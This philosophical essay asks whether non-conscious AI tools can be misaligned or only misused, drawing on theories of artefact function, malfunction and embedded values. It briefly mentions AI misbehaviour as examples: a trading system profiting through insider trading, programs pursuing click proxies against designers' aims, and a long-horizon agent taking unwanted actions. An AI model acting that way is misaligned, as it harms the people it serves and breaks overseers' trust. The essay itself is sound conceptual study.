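# Do non-conscious tools need alignment? Misuse, misalignment and the capacity to represent purposes

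## The two questions and their terms

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment means agreement between what a system aims at or does and what some person or group wants from it. Writers on AI safety usually discuss it alongside misuse, in which people use a working system for a bad end. A common view is that people can misuse tools, but only agents can be misaligned, because only agents have goals that can differ from those of the people around them. People who hold this view often add that a machine without consciousness is only a tool. If both claims are true, nobody needs to align a machine until somebody builds a conscious one.

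The claim about tools is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* calls it the "neutrality thesis", the view that technology is a neutral instrument and that its users, not the technology or its developers, are responsible for bad results. Heidegger, Ellul and other twentieth-century philosophers attacked the thesis, but it survives in writing about AI. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, an introduction for newcomers, compares AI tools with all other technologies, which people can use for good or ill, and discusses whether goals match only when it turns to agents. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 essay on ways of thinking about language models, associates the "tool" picture with much of the technology industry's defence of continued development and the "agent" picture with people who worry about human extinction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum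 and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also separate the two dangers. They argue that misaligned AI agents pose catastrophic risks, and they treat human misuse of aligned AI as a separate risk.

Two questions test the common view. Does a non-conscious tool need alignment, or is preventing misuse enough? And can there be misuse of a tool without the capacity to represent purposes? Both questions depend on words that people use loosely, especially "tool".

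### Four examples

A hammer is the simplest case. It passes the force of an arm on to a nail, and nothing goes on inside it. A thermostat does a little more, since it compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and switches the heater on or off accordingly. A program that ranks posts on a social network estimates how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share each post, combines the estimates into a score, and sorts the posts by that score.

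The last example is a software agent that works for hours unsupervised. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more. Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers on Twitter and, in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools here are programs the model can use. The model requests an action, such as running a piece of code, and surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then requests another action, and the loop continues until a stopping condition ends it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one of them after seeing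 failures that its existing tests had not captured, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

### What the word "tool" runs together

Calling something a tool usually suggests four things: somebody made it for a use, it is not conscious, it has no goals, and it acts only when somebody operates it. A hammer has all four properties, which may be why they are easy to mistake for a single property, but other objects have only some of them.

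If a tool is an artefact that someone uses to bring about a result, a stone that a camper picks up to drive in a tent peg is a borderline tool at best. Like a hammer, it has no consciousness or goals, and it moves only when the camper swings it. But the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* says that an artefact is an object that someone makes intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Nobody made the stone for any purpose, so it fails that test at first. It would soon pass if the camper kept using it, because the first blow breaks off fragments and continued hammering wears a stone into a sphere.

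Something can be used as a tool, and even bred for human use, and still be conscious. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* points out that a farmer can use a donkey as a tool, although it is a living being with drives of its own. Breeders shaped donkeys for human use, and hardly anyone doubts that donkeys feel pain. The essay explains that "tool" describes how a thing relates to its user, not what the thing itself is like. This is a problem for the common view, because the fact that people use an AI system as a tool does not by itself show what goes on inside the system.

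A business firm may have goals without being conscious. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets this condition, because it would probably set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Few people believe that a firm has experiences beyond those of its staff. A defender of the common view that goals require consciousness can reply that the goal really belongs to the managers, who are conscious. Whether this reply works depends on what it takes to have a goal.

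The remaining feature is acting only when operated. OSHA's *Hand and Power Tools* (2002) explains that American workplace rules require a hand-held power drill to have a switch that cuts the power when the worker lets go, though it may also have a lock that the same finger can release. A thermostat runs the heater all night while the household sleeps, but it is still not an agent by the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose. If an engineer altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before, and a cold room would get colder. Only the thermostat together with the process that created it meets the definition, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat.

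People who contrast tools with agents often have this last property in mind. In a 1984 interview that Willison quotes, for example, Steve Jobs described the computers of the day as tools, "responders" that did what someone asked, and said the next stage would be agents that anticipate what the user wants. But the claim that tools cannot be misaligned depends on their having no goals. Showing that the ranking program has a maker and a user, or that it has no experience, does not show that it has no goals.

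### Consciousness, represented purposes and objective functions

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Intelligence and fluent speech are distinct from consciousness, though people may take them as evidence of it.

To represent a purpose is to have an internal state that stands for an outcome to be brought about and that can guide behaviour. A carpenter has such a state when she pictures a shelf she has not yet built and uses the picture to guide each cut. The definition does not refer to experience, so it leaves open whether an unconscious system could represent a purpose. The thermostat is a hard case. Its dial setting guides what it does, but it is debatable whether the setting stands for a temperature for the thermostat itself or only for the people who read the dial.

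An objective function is the quantity that engineers train or program a system to maximize or minimize. For the ranking program, it might be the expected number of clicks and replies. This quantity is often a proxy, something measurable that engineers use in place of what people care about, such as whether users found the posts worth reading.

A system trained on an objective function does not necessarily represent that objective as a purpose. Training adjusts the numbers inside a program so that its outputs score better on the objective, and the finished program may go on scoring well without containing any state that represents the score. Kenton and colleagues make a related distinction for systems that learn from reward. They count the training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce different behaviour. In general they do not count the finished policy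 (the fixed rule for choosing actions that comes out of training), because it stays the same when the effects of its actions change. So someone who says that the ranking program "wants" clicks may be correctly describing the engineers' target but not anything inside the program.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse is, roughly, use that violates a standard for the object's use. In an example from OSHA, a worker uses a chisel as a screwdriver, and the tip breaks off and flies at someone. The standard here comes from what the chisel is for, and the worker may violate it without meaning any harm. Someone who attacks a neighbour with a hammer violates a standard that comes from law and morality, even though the hammer works well.

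Discussions of AI mostly concern the second sort of case. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* defines misuse as "humans using AIs to do bad things", and Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual scheme, in which misuse means that the people involved wanted the bad outcome. (Both question how useful these definitions are.) *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the AI brings about and what its ill-intentioned user wants. These accounts of misuse don't fit the worker with the chisel, whose mishap would count as an "accident" in the scheme Grace describes. The slogan that tools can only be misused therefore covers many more cases in a workshop than in a debate about AI.

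A malfunction is a failure of the artefact itself, as when the head flies off a hammer during an ordinary blow because the handle had worked loose. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) requires that the artefact fail to perform its intended function, where that function is physically possible, while a competent operator is trying to use it for that function in the conditions for which its makers designed it. By these conditions, a car with an empty tank has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old. Nor has an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies, since no amulet could. The broken chisel did not malfunction either, because the worker was not using it as a chisel.

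Misalignment is, provisionally, a mismatch between what an AI system aims at or does and what some person or group wants from it. Definitions differ over whether aims or behaviour should count. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the everyday example of an investment assistant that learns from its user's ratings. A cautious woman rates safe bets highly, so the assistant learns to make only those, although some short-term risk might have served her long-term caution better. Nothing has broken, she has followed the instructions, and she may even be pleased with the assistant. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that makes its money by insider trading is misaligned, whereas one that behaves erratically and makes no money is incapable.

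The boundary between misalignment and the side effects of a tool is less clear. The same essay classes recommendation systems, which are similar to the program that ranks posts, as tools, and treats the social division they can amplify as an unintended result of well-meant use. But if the division arises because the program maximises clicks when people wanted something else from it, the case is hard to distinguish from that of the investment assistant. Anyone who still calls the division a side effect needs to explain how the two cases differ.

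### Three readings of the second question

The phrase "without the capacity to represent purposes" can describe the tool, its user, or everyone, and the answer depends on which is meant.

If the question is whether people can misuse a tool that cannot represent purposes, the answer seems to be an easy yes. A chisel represents nothing, yet safety officials warn against misusing it. Anyone who denies that people can misuse mindless objects has to explain why this ordinary way of talking is mistaken.

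Misuse is harder to identify when the user is the one that cannot represent purposes. For example, if a technician loads the wrong rack into a factory robot that repeats a fixed series of movements, the robot may spend the night driving screws with chisels. This is clearly the wrong way to treat chisels. One could say that the robot misuses them, that the technician misuses them through the robot, or that this is an accident and not misuse. The choice depends on whether a misuser must have some purpose in mind. The same question arises for software agents, which routinely use programs that other people wrote for their own purposes.

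On the widest reading, nobody represents purposes, whether designer, user or bystander. Baker holds that artefacts and their functions could not exist in such a world: "Nothing would be a carburetor in a world without intentional activity." If she is right, a chisel-shaped piece of steel in that world has no purpose, so nothing done to it could violate one. Yet biologists ascribe functions to hearts without supposing that anyone intended them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no generally accepted theory covers both the biologist's and the engineer's notion of function. A spider's web falls between a heart and an engineered artefact. The spider makes it, and it plainly has a purpose, but since spiders weave by instinct, it is doubtful that any spider had that purpose in mind.

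## How a thing without a mind can have a purpose

Philosophers disagree about how far the functions of artefacts depend on minds. Some think a hammer is for driving nails because of what people believe about hammers and plan to do with them. Others think it is for driving nails because earlier hammers did this well and people therefore made more of them, much as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood.

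*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) lists four ordinary facts that either kind of theory has to account for. First, an artefact's function differs from its other effects. For example, a car is for transporting people, although it also makes noise. Second, an artefact can malfunction. Third, its function is related to its physical make-up. Fourth, people sometimes invent artefacts whose function is entirely new. Theories based on history have the most difficulty explaining this last fact.

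### Plans and beliefs

Houkes and Vermaas start from use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, including handling objects, that somebody takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, a person pours water into the pot, fills the filter with ground coffee, switches the pot on and waits. Designers work out such plans and pass them on to users. Designers often also describe a new object that the plan calls for, but Houkes and Vermaas treat this as a secondary part of designing.

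Their theory of function, the ICE theory, takes its initials from the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary theories whose elements it combines. It specifies when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an item. Suppose that the item is the coffee pot, and that the capacity in question is passing hot water through ground coffee. A person can justifiably ascribe this capacity to the pot as its function, relative to the coffee-making plan and to some body of evidence, if and only if she meets all of these conditions:

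- She believes that the pot has the capacity to pass hot water through ground coffee.
- She believes that the plan leads to its goal, a fresh cup of coffee, partly because the pot has this capacity.
- She can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
- Either she has communicated the plan to other people and testified to these beliefs, as a designer does, or she has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them, as a user does.

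An ordinary user can meet the third condition without knowing any physics, because she has read the manual and the pot made coffee yesterday. Franssen observes in *The normativity of artefacts* that few users could say which physical features make their possessions work, and that their evidence is mostly social: somebody designed the thing for this job, and it has done the job before. The pot also gurgles and warms the worktop, but these effects are not among its functions because no step of the plan depends on them.

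Aspirin shows how much a thing's function depends, in this theory, on the plan for using it. People take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. These two plans rely on different capacities of the drug. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that a tablet is a painkiller when somebody takes it as part of the first plan and a blood thinner when somebody takes it as part of the second. Aspirin acquired its newer function when people worked out and communicated a new plan, which required no change inside the tablet.

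Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, doubts that use plans cover enough cases. Babies wear clothes without following a plan, and a prison may look forbidding in order to deter people who will never set foot in it. He also thinks Houkes and Vermaas are wrong to put the use plan before the design of the object. The idea that visitors to the Sydney Opera House would linger in the foyers over the view of the harbour was part of the architect's design, not a plan he was given beforehand. Bamford prefers to start from the design brief, the set of requirements that a thing has to satisfy under the conditions in which people expect to use it. The function still depends on somebody's thoughts, but those of clients and users matter most, because a brief expresses what they want.

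### Selection and reproduction

An etiological account explains a thing's function by its causal history. Ruth Millikan's version, from the 1980s, covers both living things and artefacts, and *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton 2020) builds on it. In biology, a trait's function is the effect that helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and so explains why organisms have the trait today. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it has the same ancestry as a healthy one. Nobody chooses anything in natural selection, so if the account is right, hearts would have purposes even in a world without minds.

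Eaton extends the account to artefacts through animal breeding. Hunters bred basset hounds for long ears, which help to trap scent. Few American owners now hunt with their bassets, but breeders keep the ears long because people find them cute, so the ears' function has changed. Forks have a similar history. The first forks had two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving. Makers then produced versions with three and four tines, which are better for lifting food to the mouth, and people kept copying them for that reason. People also use them to whisk eggs, but that is not why they keep making forks. A thing can also have a function it rarely performs. Paper clips are for holding papers together, but according to a survey that Eaton cites, only one in ten ever does.

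Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson propose a variant that replaces survival with success in the market. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) quotes their definition. A kind of thing has a function, whatever its designer intended, if it exists now because its recent predecessors met some need or want by performing that function, which led people to make and distribute more.

Beth Preston argues against giving designers a special role. As Bamford reports her case, she holds that if a designer's purpose settles what an artefact is for, a user's purpose should settle it equally well, so preferring the designer is arbitrary. Designers also do not know or control whether other people will later copy the thing, or for what use. And she regards the separate role of the designer as a recent Western idea. In Plato, the flute player tells the maker what kind of flutes to make. Eaton's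 example of the phonograph fits her argument. Edison expected people to use it for dictation, talking books and preserving the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music. But buyers wanted music, manufacturers kept the modifications that served it, and playing music became what phonographs were for. Eaton adds that a maker's goal could enter an inanimate object only by something like magic.

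Bamford replies that designers have an obligation rather than a privilege, since their job is to satisfy users' purposes. He also doubts that past success explains why people keep making a thing. People make tools for the use they expect, so if a country were about to adopt metric units, manufacturers would stop making carpenters' rules marked in inches, however well those rules had worked in the past. His main example is the fire escape, which New York City began to require on large tenements in 1860. Tenants stored belongings, dried washing and slept on fire escapes because their rooms were cramped, and many of the structures were useless in a fire. They were still for escaping from fires, and landlords put up more of them because the law required an escape route.

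A defender of the historical account could accept this example, because the lawmakers' expectations are part of the history that explains why the fire escapes exist. New inventions are harder to accommodate. The first moon-landing vehicle had no predecessors, yet it plainly had a function. Millikan handles such cases by letting new tools derive their functions from their designers' intentions. Preston does not allow this, and accepts that a novel artefact has no proper function. It may have what she calls a system function, which is a thing's contribution to some larger arrangement. Her chapter in *Doing Things with Things* gives the example of beer, which has the proper function of a drink for humans but the system function of slug bait where gardeners set it out in saucers. By the same reasoning, a prototype can opener has a system function if it opens cans. If it doesn't open them, it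 has no function of either kind, which makes it difficult to say what its inventor has failed at.

Artefacts that could never work are also a problem for the historical account. For years people bought lotions to cure baldness, although the lotions did not make hair grow. Preston's later definition covers such cases by saying that an artefact has the function of producing an effect if that effect, whether or not it ever occurs, helps to explain how people used earlier examples and why they made more. Bamford objects that an effect that never happened explains nothing. The lotions did not make men taller either, and nobody thinks that this was their function. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* also argues that the definition cannot account for the sense in which an artefact is supposed to do something. The obvious repair is to say that the lotions sold because buyers believed they would make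 hair grow. This explanation avoids appealing to the designer but still relies on beliefs, so for artefacts, at least, the historical account seems to need minds somewhere in the history.

### Good, poor and broken

A thing with a purpose can serve it well or badly. Franssen traces this standard to the reasons of people who might use the thing. On his account, to call an artefact a good one of its kind is to say that it has certain features, and that these give anyone who wants the result of using that kind of artefact a reason to use this one. A good knife, for example, gives anyone who wants something cut a reason to cut with it. This holds only if the person knows the use plan, and their abilities and circumstances are those the plan presupposes, so a good car gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive it to school.

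"x is a malfunctioning K" means that x has certain features that give a person a reason not to use it for K-ing. This reason applies only to K-ing. The owner of a burnt-out iron has a reason not to iron with it, but it still works well as a paperweight.

Franssen also says "a reason" rather than "a conclusive reason". In his example, Jack means to rob a bank and finds that his gun has jammed. He may use it anyway, since waving it about will probably be enough. Jill wants to kill her boss, and her gun has also jammed, but she might still hope that he will die of fright. Only someone who definitely wants to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason to leave the gun at home. One could reply that a gun is only for firing bullets, so Jack and Jill are using theirs for something else, as the owner of the iron is. Franssen leaves this open, so it is often unclear how narrowly to describe a function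 before calling something broken.

Neither a sugar cube nor an aeroplane with a wrecked engine can fly anyone from Amsterdam to Dublin, but only the aeroplane is malfunctioning. Franssen explains that this is because somebody designed the aeroplane to fly. For the same reason, he thinks that natural objects cannot malfunction, so a stick that snaps while someone is prying open a paint tin has not malfunctioned. Nor, in his view, can artefacts malfunction when people use them for some accidental purpose. Design can also outweigh performance in determining what a thing is. The first jet engines were still jet engines, even though they often exploded or collapsed within seconds. On Franssen's analysis, saying that something is an artefact of a certain kind is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it works. It means that a person has a reason to believe she would have a reason to use the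 thing if she wanted the result it was designed to produce.

Franssen's analysis fits well with Baker's conditions for malfunction, although hers concern a failure on some occasion and his concerns the state of the object. On both accounts, a device that has merely run out of fuel or battery power would not count as malfunctioning. Baker lists several sources of real malfunction: a poor choice of material, such as soft metal for a key; defective material, such as mortar with too much sand in it; a bad design, such as the Ford Pinto's petrol tank, which exploded on impact; and damage, such as the hole in the space shuttle Columbia's wing. In some cases, whether an object is malfunctioning can depend on who is judging. Franssen mentions a computer with a virus, which is malfunctioning for an owner who knows only the software that came with it but works as reliably as ever for one who can remove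 the virus.

Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by distinguishing proper use from effective use. Proper use follows a plan that society has accepted, usually because recognised designers produced it. Effective use follows a plan that it is rational to carry out. The two normally coincide, but they differ when designers make mistakes. For Eaton, a spoon with a hole in it is broken because it cannot do what people copied earlier spoons for. Franssen would say that a diner has a reason not to eat soup with it. All three explanations refer to facts about people or about the spoon's physical condition and past, not to anything inside the spoon that represents eating soup.

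### A stone, a forgotten tool and a trained model

The accounts disagree about a stone that a camper uses to drive in tent pegs. Under the ICE theory, she can justifiably call driving pegs its function if she tells her companions how to use it and has good reason to think it will work. Houkes and Vermaas find this awkward, because any natural object would become an artefact as soon as somebody planned a use for it. They note that people even use Jupiter, to speed up space probes. Their final definition of an artefact therefore also requires that somebody intentionally produced the object, which excludes the stone. On the etiological account, a stone that nobody has copied has no proper function, though Preston could give it a system function. Franssen would say that it "makes" a good hammer without being one, so if it cracked, no hammer would have malfunctioned.

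Eaton imagines an archaeologist from Mars who reaches Earth after an explosion has killed everyone. She finds two physically almost identical objects in distant places. She can rule out trousers and drinking vessels by chemical analysis and careful measurement, but she cannot work out what the objects are for this way. On Eaton's account there is still a right answer, because the objects had a history of selection whether or not anyone remembers it. The two objects might even have different histories and so different functions.

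Houkes and Vermaas allow a different verdict. If artefacts are simply objects that belong to use plans, they stop being artefacts once everybody forgets the plans. On Houkes and Vermaas's final definition, artefacts remain permanently distinct from natural things because somebody made them, but what kind of artefact they are depends on use plans, and the Martian may devise a new plan. The etiological verdict seems closer to how archaeologists work, since they try to find out what a thing was for and believe they can be wrong. But an object can lose its purpose, and the plan-based account describes that change better.

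A trained model raises a new difficulty because nobody designed its workings in detail. Engineers who build a program to rank posts choose its general structure, training examples and objective function. But training sets its internal numbers, and the engineers may be unable to explain how the program arrives at its estimates.

This does not stop the program from having a function on the ICE theory. The engineers believe that it can estimate how likely a user is to reply to a post, they plan to sort posts by those estimates, and they can justify their belief by testing the program on examples not used in training. They are like the coffee drinker who knows that her pot works but not how, except that her pot has a designer who does know. The justification for the program rests on the tests alone, so it is only as good as the tests are similar to later use. Bamford makes a similar point about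 crash tests in reply to Françoise Longy, who had argued that a prototype airbag trigger acquires its function by winning a comparison in the laboratory, as a biological trait acquires one by natural selection. Bamford answers that natural selection takes place in real life, whereas engineers have to infer from laboratory results what will happen on the road.

Training also somewhat resembles selection. It keeps changes that improve the program's score, so a pattern in the finished program is arguably there because of what it did for the score. But training usually adjusts a single set of numbers and does not breed from a population of successful ancestors. Companies do copy the versions that perform well and discard the others, which is closer to what happened to forks. Millikan's theory also lets an item derive a function from the device that produced it. Engineers use the training procedure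 to produce programs that rank posts, so a program could derive that function from the procedure.

The two kinds of account can then disagree about what the program is for. Suppose the engineers meant it to show people posts worth reading, but training rewarded clicks. The program is for finding worthwhile posts if its purpose comes from the engineers' plan, and for getting clicks if its purpose comes from the history of its training. If people click on rubbish, it does well at getting clicks but badly at finding worthwhile posts. An etiologist might still side with the engineers by counting their reasons for building the program as part of its history, but she would have to say which part of the history matters. That question hardly arose with forks, because the people who copied them and the people who ate with them wanted much the same thing.

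On either account, the program can have a purpose without containing any state that represents that purpose. Its purpose comes from what the engineers believe and plan, or from the process that made the program and kept it in use. Both accounts still allow the program to contain such a state, and whether a machine can have goals of its own is a separate question.

### Whether a designed object carries values

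One can accept that artefacts have purposes and still hold that they are neutral between good and bad ends. Joseph Pitt defends this view in a 2014 essay, *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. He argues that values belong to people, who act on them, and that nobody can find a value in an object. An engineer's drawing of a bridge shows materials and dimensions, and the bridge's height, where a critic might locate a value, is just a distance. He adds that many people with different values contribute to any large design, so even if objects could contain values, a bridge would contain too many for the claim to be informative.

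Pitt's example of a bridge comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Following a biographer of the New York planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people, who depended on buses, away from Jones Beach. On this account, the bridges would go on excluding them after Moses died, whatever drivers on the parkway thought. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later challenged the story, pointing out that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, so the bridges' height could not have been what kept buses out.

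Winner also describes a mechanical tomato harvester whose cost and size favoured large farms in California. Many small growers gave up and many workers lost their jobs, although he does not accuse the machine's developers of plotting this. He argues that some technologies practically require a certain social order, as nuclear weapons require a strict chain of command. Radder, in *Why Technologies Are Inherently Normative*, gives a more general reason why technologies make demands on people. A technology keeps working only while people maintain the right conditions around it. Even a washing machine needs clean water, safe electricity, people who can repair it and users with the skill to run it. Relying on a technology therefore means relying on people to do some things and not do others, and Radder defines a norm as a socially embedded directive about what people should or should not say or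 do.

Pitt could grant all of this and say that it concerns the effects of objects and the demands people make on one another. His argument that nobody can find a value in the bridge is weaker, because it would rule out functions too. Eaton quotes the designer David Pye, who did reject functions on such grounds, writing that "'Function' will not square with physics." If a coffee pot can be for making coffee because of plans and history, with no purpose to be found in its parts, then a value might belong to an object in the same indirect way. Franssen suggests how when he says that a public litter basket is morally good in the sense that its features give people a moral reason to promote its use, whatever they want. He separates this from working well, since the quality of a knife has no bearing on whether one may kill a neighbour with it.

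Ibo van de Poel's *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020) applies an account of this indirect sort to AI. He distinguishes the values that designers intend, the values that a design embodies and the values that people realise when they use it. A design embodies a value if it meets both of two conditions: its designers intended it to serve that value, and using it properly tends to do so. In his view an AI system includes people and institutions as well as software, so the rules that staff follow can embody values too. Software that adapts to its surroundings may lose a value that its designers had successfully built in, so he wants people to monitor such systems after release and redesign them where necessary.

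Michael Klenk objects that designers' intentions are often hard to discover, and that an account tied to them cannot explain how an object's values change. He looks instead at what an object makes easy or hard for people to do. The choice between these accounts matters when a system does harm that nobody intended. Suppose a hiring program trained on past decisions learns to mark women down, although its developers wanted it to be fair. On van de Poel's account, the program does not embody fairness, but it does not embody a preference for men either, because nobody designed it to favor them. Klenk's approach lets us say that it does embody that preference, because it makes it harder for women to get the job.

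## What counts as misuse, and who must represent the purpose

Suppose an employer runs that hiring program exactly as its instructions direct and, without knowing it, turns away good candidates because they are women. She has treated them unfairly, but it is not obvious that she has misused the program, since she used it for the job its developers sold it for. Calling this misuse means applying a moral standard, while someone who denies that it is misuse is probably thinking of the developers' plan.

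People may call a way of using a tool misuse because it doesn't work, isn't the accepted way to use such a tool, breaks the developer's terms, or is morally wrong.

### Four standards that come apart

Franssen's encyclopaedia entry *Technical Functions* gives the example of opening a paint can with a Phillips screwdriver. This is a poor choice of means, because the tool will not do the job smoothly, but Franssen thinks it hardly worth discouraging on moral grounds. A flat-bladed screwdriver usually opens the can and does no harm, and decorators often use one, although manufacturers commonly warn against prying with it.

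Murder with a good knife is effective but wrong, as in Franssen's example of the neighbour. The murderer may still be using the knife for its function, which is cutting. Scheele (2006) makes the similar point in *Social Norms in Artefact Use* that shooting is the proper use of a gun, although shooting people is wrong in most contexts.

Doctors sometimes prescribe propranolol, a drug approved for high blood pressure and several other conditions, to musicians with stage fright. This is off-label use, meaning use for something the drug's official label does not cover. The drug steadies many players' hands and the medical profession accepts the practice, so the label is the only standard it departs from. A developer's terms can also conflict with morality. A researcher might open accounts under invented names to test whether a housing website shows different flats to black and white customers.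 If the site's terms forbid invented names, she has broken them, though her reason may be admirable.

It is harder to say what makes a use the accepted one. Like Houkes and Vermaas, Scheele separates proper use from merely effective use and thinks the designer usually decides which use is proper. But he argues that designers have this authority only because society gives it to them, and that a thing's function would soon change if everybody came to use it differently.

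Franssen describes accepted use as an institution, by which he means a stable pattern of action that people socially enforce. Standing on chairs is a stable pattern, but it has not become what chairs are for, because no special rights or duties go with it. Someone who stands on a swivel chair and falls off has only himself to blame, whereas someone whose car doesn't start can complain to the manufacturer or to the mechanic who last repaired it. Franssen explains the difference by saying that a designer who hands over a product makes something like a promise about how it will behave when people follow the instructions, but no one makes such a promise about uses people invent themselves.

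Calling something misuse therefore partly assigns responsibility for what goes wrong, which gives a manufacturer a motive to describe accidents this way. But a user who misuses something hasn't necessarily broken a rule. Scheele compares functions to what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an order to take a civilian's van requires a soldier to disregard the owner's property rights when deciding what to do, unless some higher consideration gives him reason to disobey. Functions are weaker than orders, in Scheele's view. Nobody minds if a person weighs down papers with a phone, and people often admire an inventive use. The function mainly affects who is responsible for a failure.

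Definitions of misuse in AI safety tend to combine several of these standards. Google DeepMind's, for example, requires that the user intends harm and that the developer does not want it. The decorator, the off-label prescriber and the employer would not be misusers under such a definition.

### Whether a tool must represent its own purpose

Someone who doubts that people can misuse a mindless tool might argue as follows:

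- To misuse a tool is to use it contrary to its purpose.
- A thing has a purpose only if it can represent that purpose.
- A mindless tool cannot represent purposes.
- Therefore nobody can misuse a mindless tool.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but if it were true, no warning about chisels would make sense. The mistake is the claim that a thing must represent a purpose to have one. A coffee pot is for making coffee because of people's plans, or because of the history of earlier coffee pots, and neither explanation requires the pot to represent anything.

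The claim sounds plausible because "purpose" can mean either what a thing is for or what it is trying to achieve, but neither meaning makes both premises true. A signpost is for directing walkers, but it isn't trying to do anything. If a purpose is what a thing is trying to achieve, then only something that can represent a purpose can have one. But then misuse is not use contrary to the tool's purpose, because a vandal who turns a signpost round misuses it even though the signpost has no aims. If a purpose is what a thing is for, that account of misuse is reasonable, but a signpost can have a purpose without representing anything.

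A defender could say that the signpost's purpose belongs to the council that put it up. This may be right, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the vandal acts contrary to the purpose the council gave the signpost. A more cautious premise would be that a thing has a purpose only if somebody represents that purpose, or once did. That is plausible for artefacts, and Baker holds something close to it. However, it rules out misuse only for objects that nobody ever had a purpose for, and every AI system has developers who built it for something.

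The argument's account of misuse is also too narrow, since it mentions only the tool's purpose. A camper who throws a stone through a window does wrong with it, although nobody made the stone for anything. It sounds odd to call this misuse of a stone rather than vandalism with one, which suggests that "misuse" normally implies a right way to use the thing. But in debates about AI, people often mean by the word only that someone did harm with a machine, which doesn't require the machine to have a purpose.

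It is also open to question whether a mindless tool really cannot represent purposes. But the argument fails even if it can't.

### Who treats a use as right or wrong

If the tool need not represent its purpose, perhaps the user must represent her own goal, the tool's purpose, or a rule about how people ought to use it. Scheele treats use as a kind of intentional action, which implies that a user has some goal. A man who trips and knocks over a lamp has not used the lamp. But a user can misuse a tool without knowing what it is for. Someone who has never seen a chisel and levers open a crate with one is misusing it, and may break the tip just as a carpenter who knew better might.

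Her ignorance does affect whether anyone should blame her. People normally blame a user only if she could have known she was doing something wrong. Experiments with young children and chimpanzees are relevant to who can know this, although several measure something simpler.

In an experiment reported in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts* (Casler and Kelemen, 2005), an adult turned on a light by pushing an unfamiliar tool into a slot in a box as a child watched. She also let the child handle a different-looking tool and pointed out that it would fit the slot equally well. Then she asked which tool the child needed to turn on the light, and which to crush a cracker. Two-year-olds (average age two years and seven months) chose the tool they had seen in use 77% of the time for the light but only 31% of the time for the cracker. They made similar choices one to three days later,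 and when asked which tool their teacher, who had not been there, would need. In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds usually preferred the tool they had seen in use even when it was out of easy reach and an equally good one lay close by.

Slightly younger children did not reserve the tool for one job. Casler and Kelemen (2007), in *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months*, showed 24 children who had just turned two how to ring a bell with one of two tools. The children chose that tool 75% of the time for ringing the bell and 71% of the time for crushing dried pasta. They had learned that the tool was good for ringing the bell, but apparently not that this was its only purpose.

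These studies show which tool a child prefers, but a child can prefer one tool without thinking it wrong to use another. Casler, Terziyan and Greene (2009), in *Toddlers view artifact function normatively*, tested whether children object to atypical uses. Thirty-two children aged two and three learned the functions of six artefacts, some familiar and some new, then watched a puppet use them, sometimes in atypical ways. The children protested at the atypical uses. Some told the puppet off, reported it to the experimenter or tried to teach it, but the researchers also counted weaker signs as protest, such as laughing, looking puzzled or staring. They concluded that toddlers are aware of right and wrong ways to use things.

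The children in that experiment had always seen the normal use first, so they may have been defending whatever they saw first. In *Young children's reasoning of artifact function across different contexts*, a supervised student project with 37 three- and four-year-olds, Underwood (2010) reversed the order for some of them. One puppet rolled play dough with a baby's bottle and let the child try, and then another puppet fed a doll with the bottle. Children objected to the feeding, with responses such as "No! It's for rolling play dough!" In the group that saw such odd uses first, the average protest score was 1.56 for the odd uses and 5.11 for the normal ones that followed. Defeyter, Underwood and German (2011) report a similar pattern among 80 children in a conference paper with the same title.

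When Underwood asked the children at the end what bottles are for, 92% gave the normal function, and four of the nine children in that group had objected to the odd uses when they first saw them. She suggests that the first demonstration worked like a rule in a game. Children playing football with a jumper as a goalpost know that jumpers are for wearing, but they would protest if someone put it on mid-match. If she is right, a three-year-old can keep track of what a thing is for while enforcing a different, temporary rule about how to use it.

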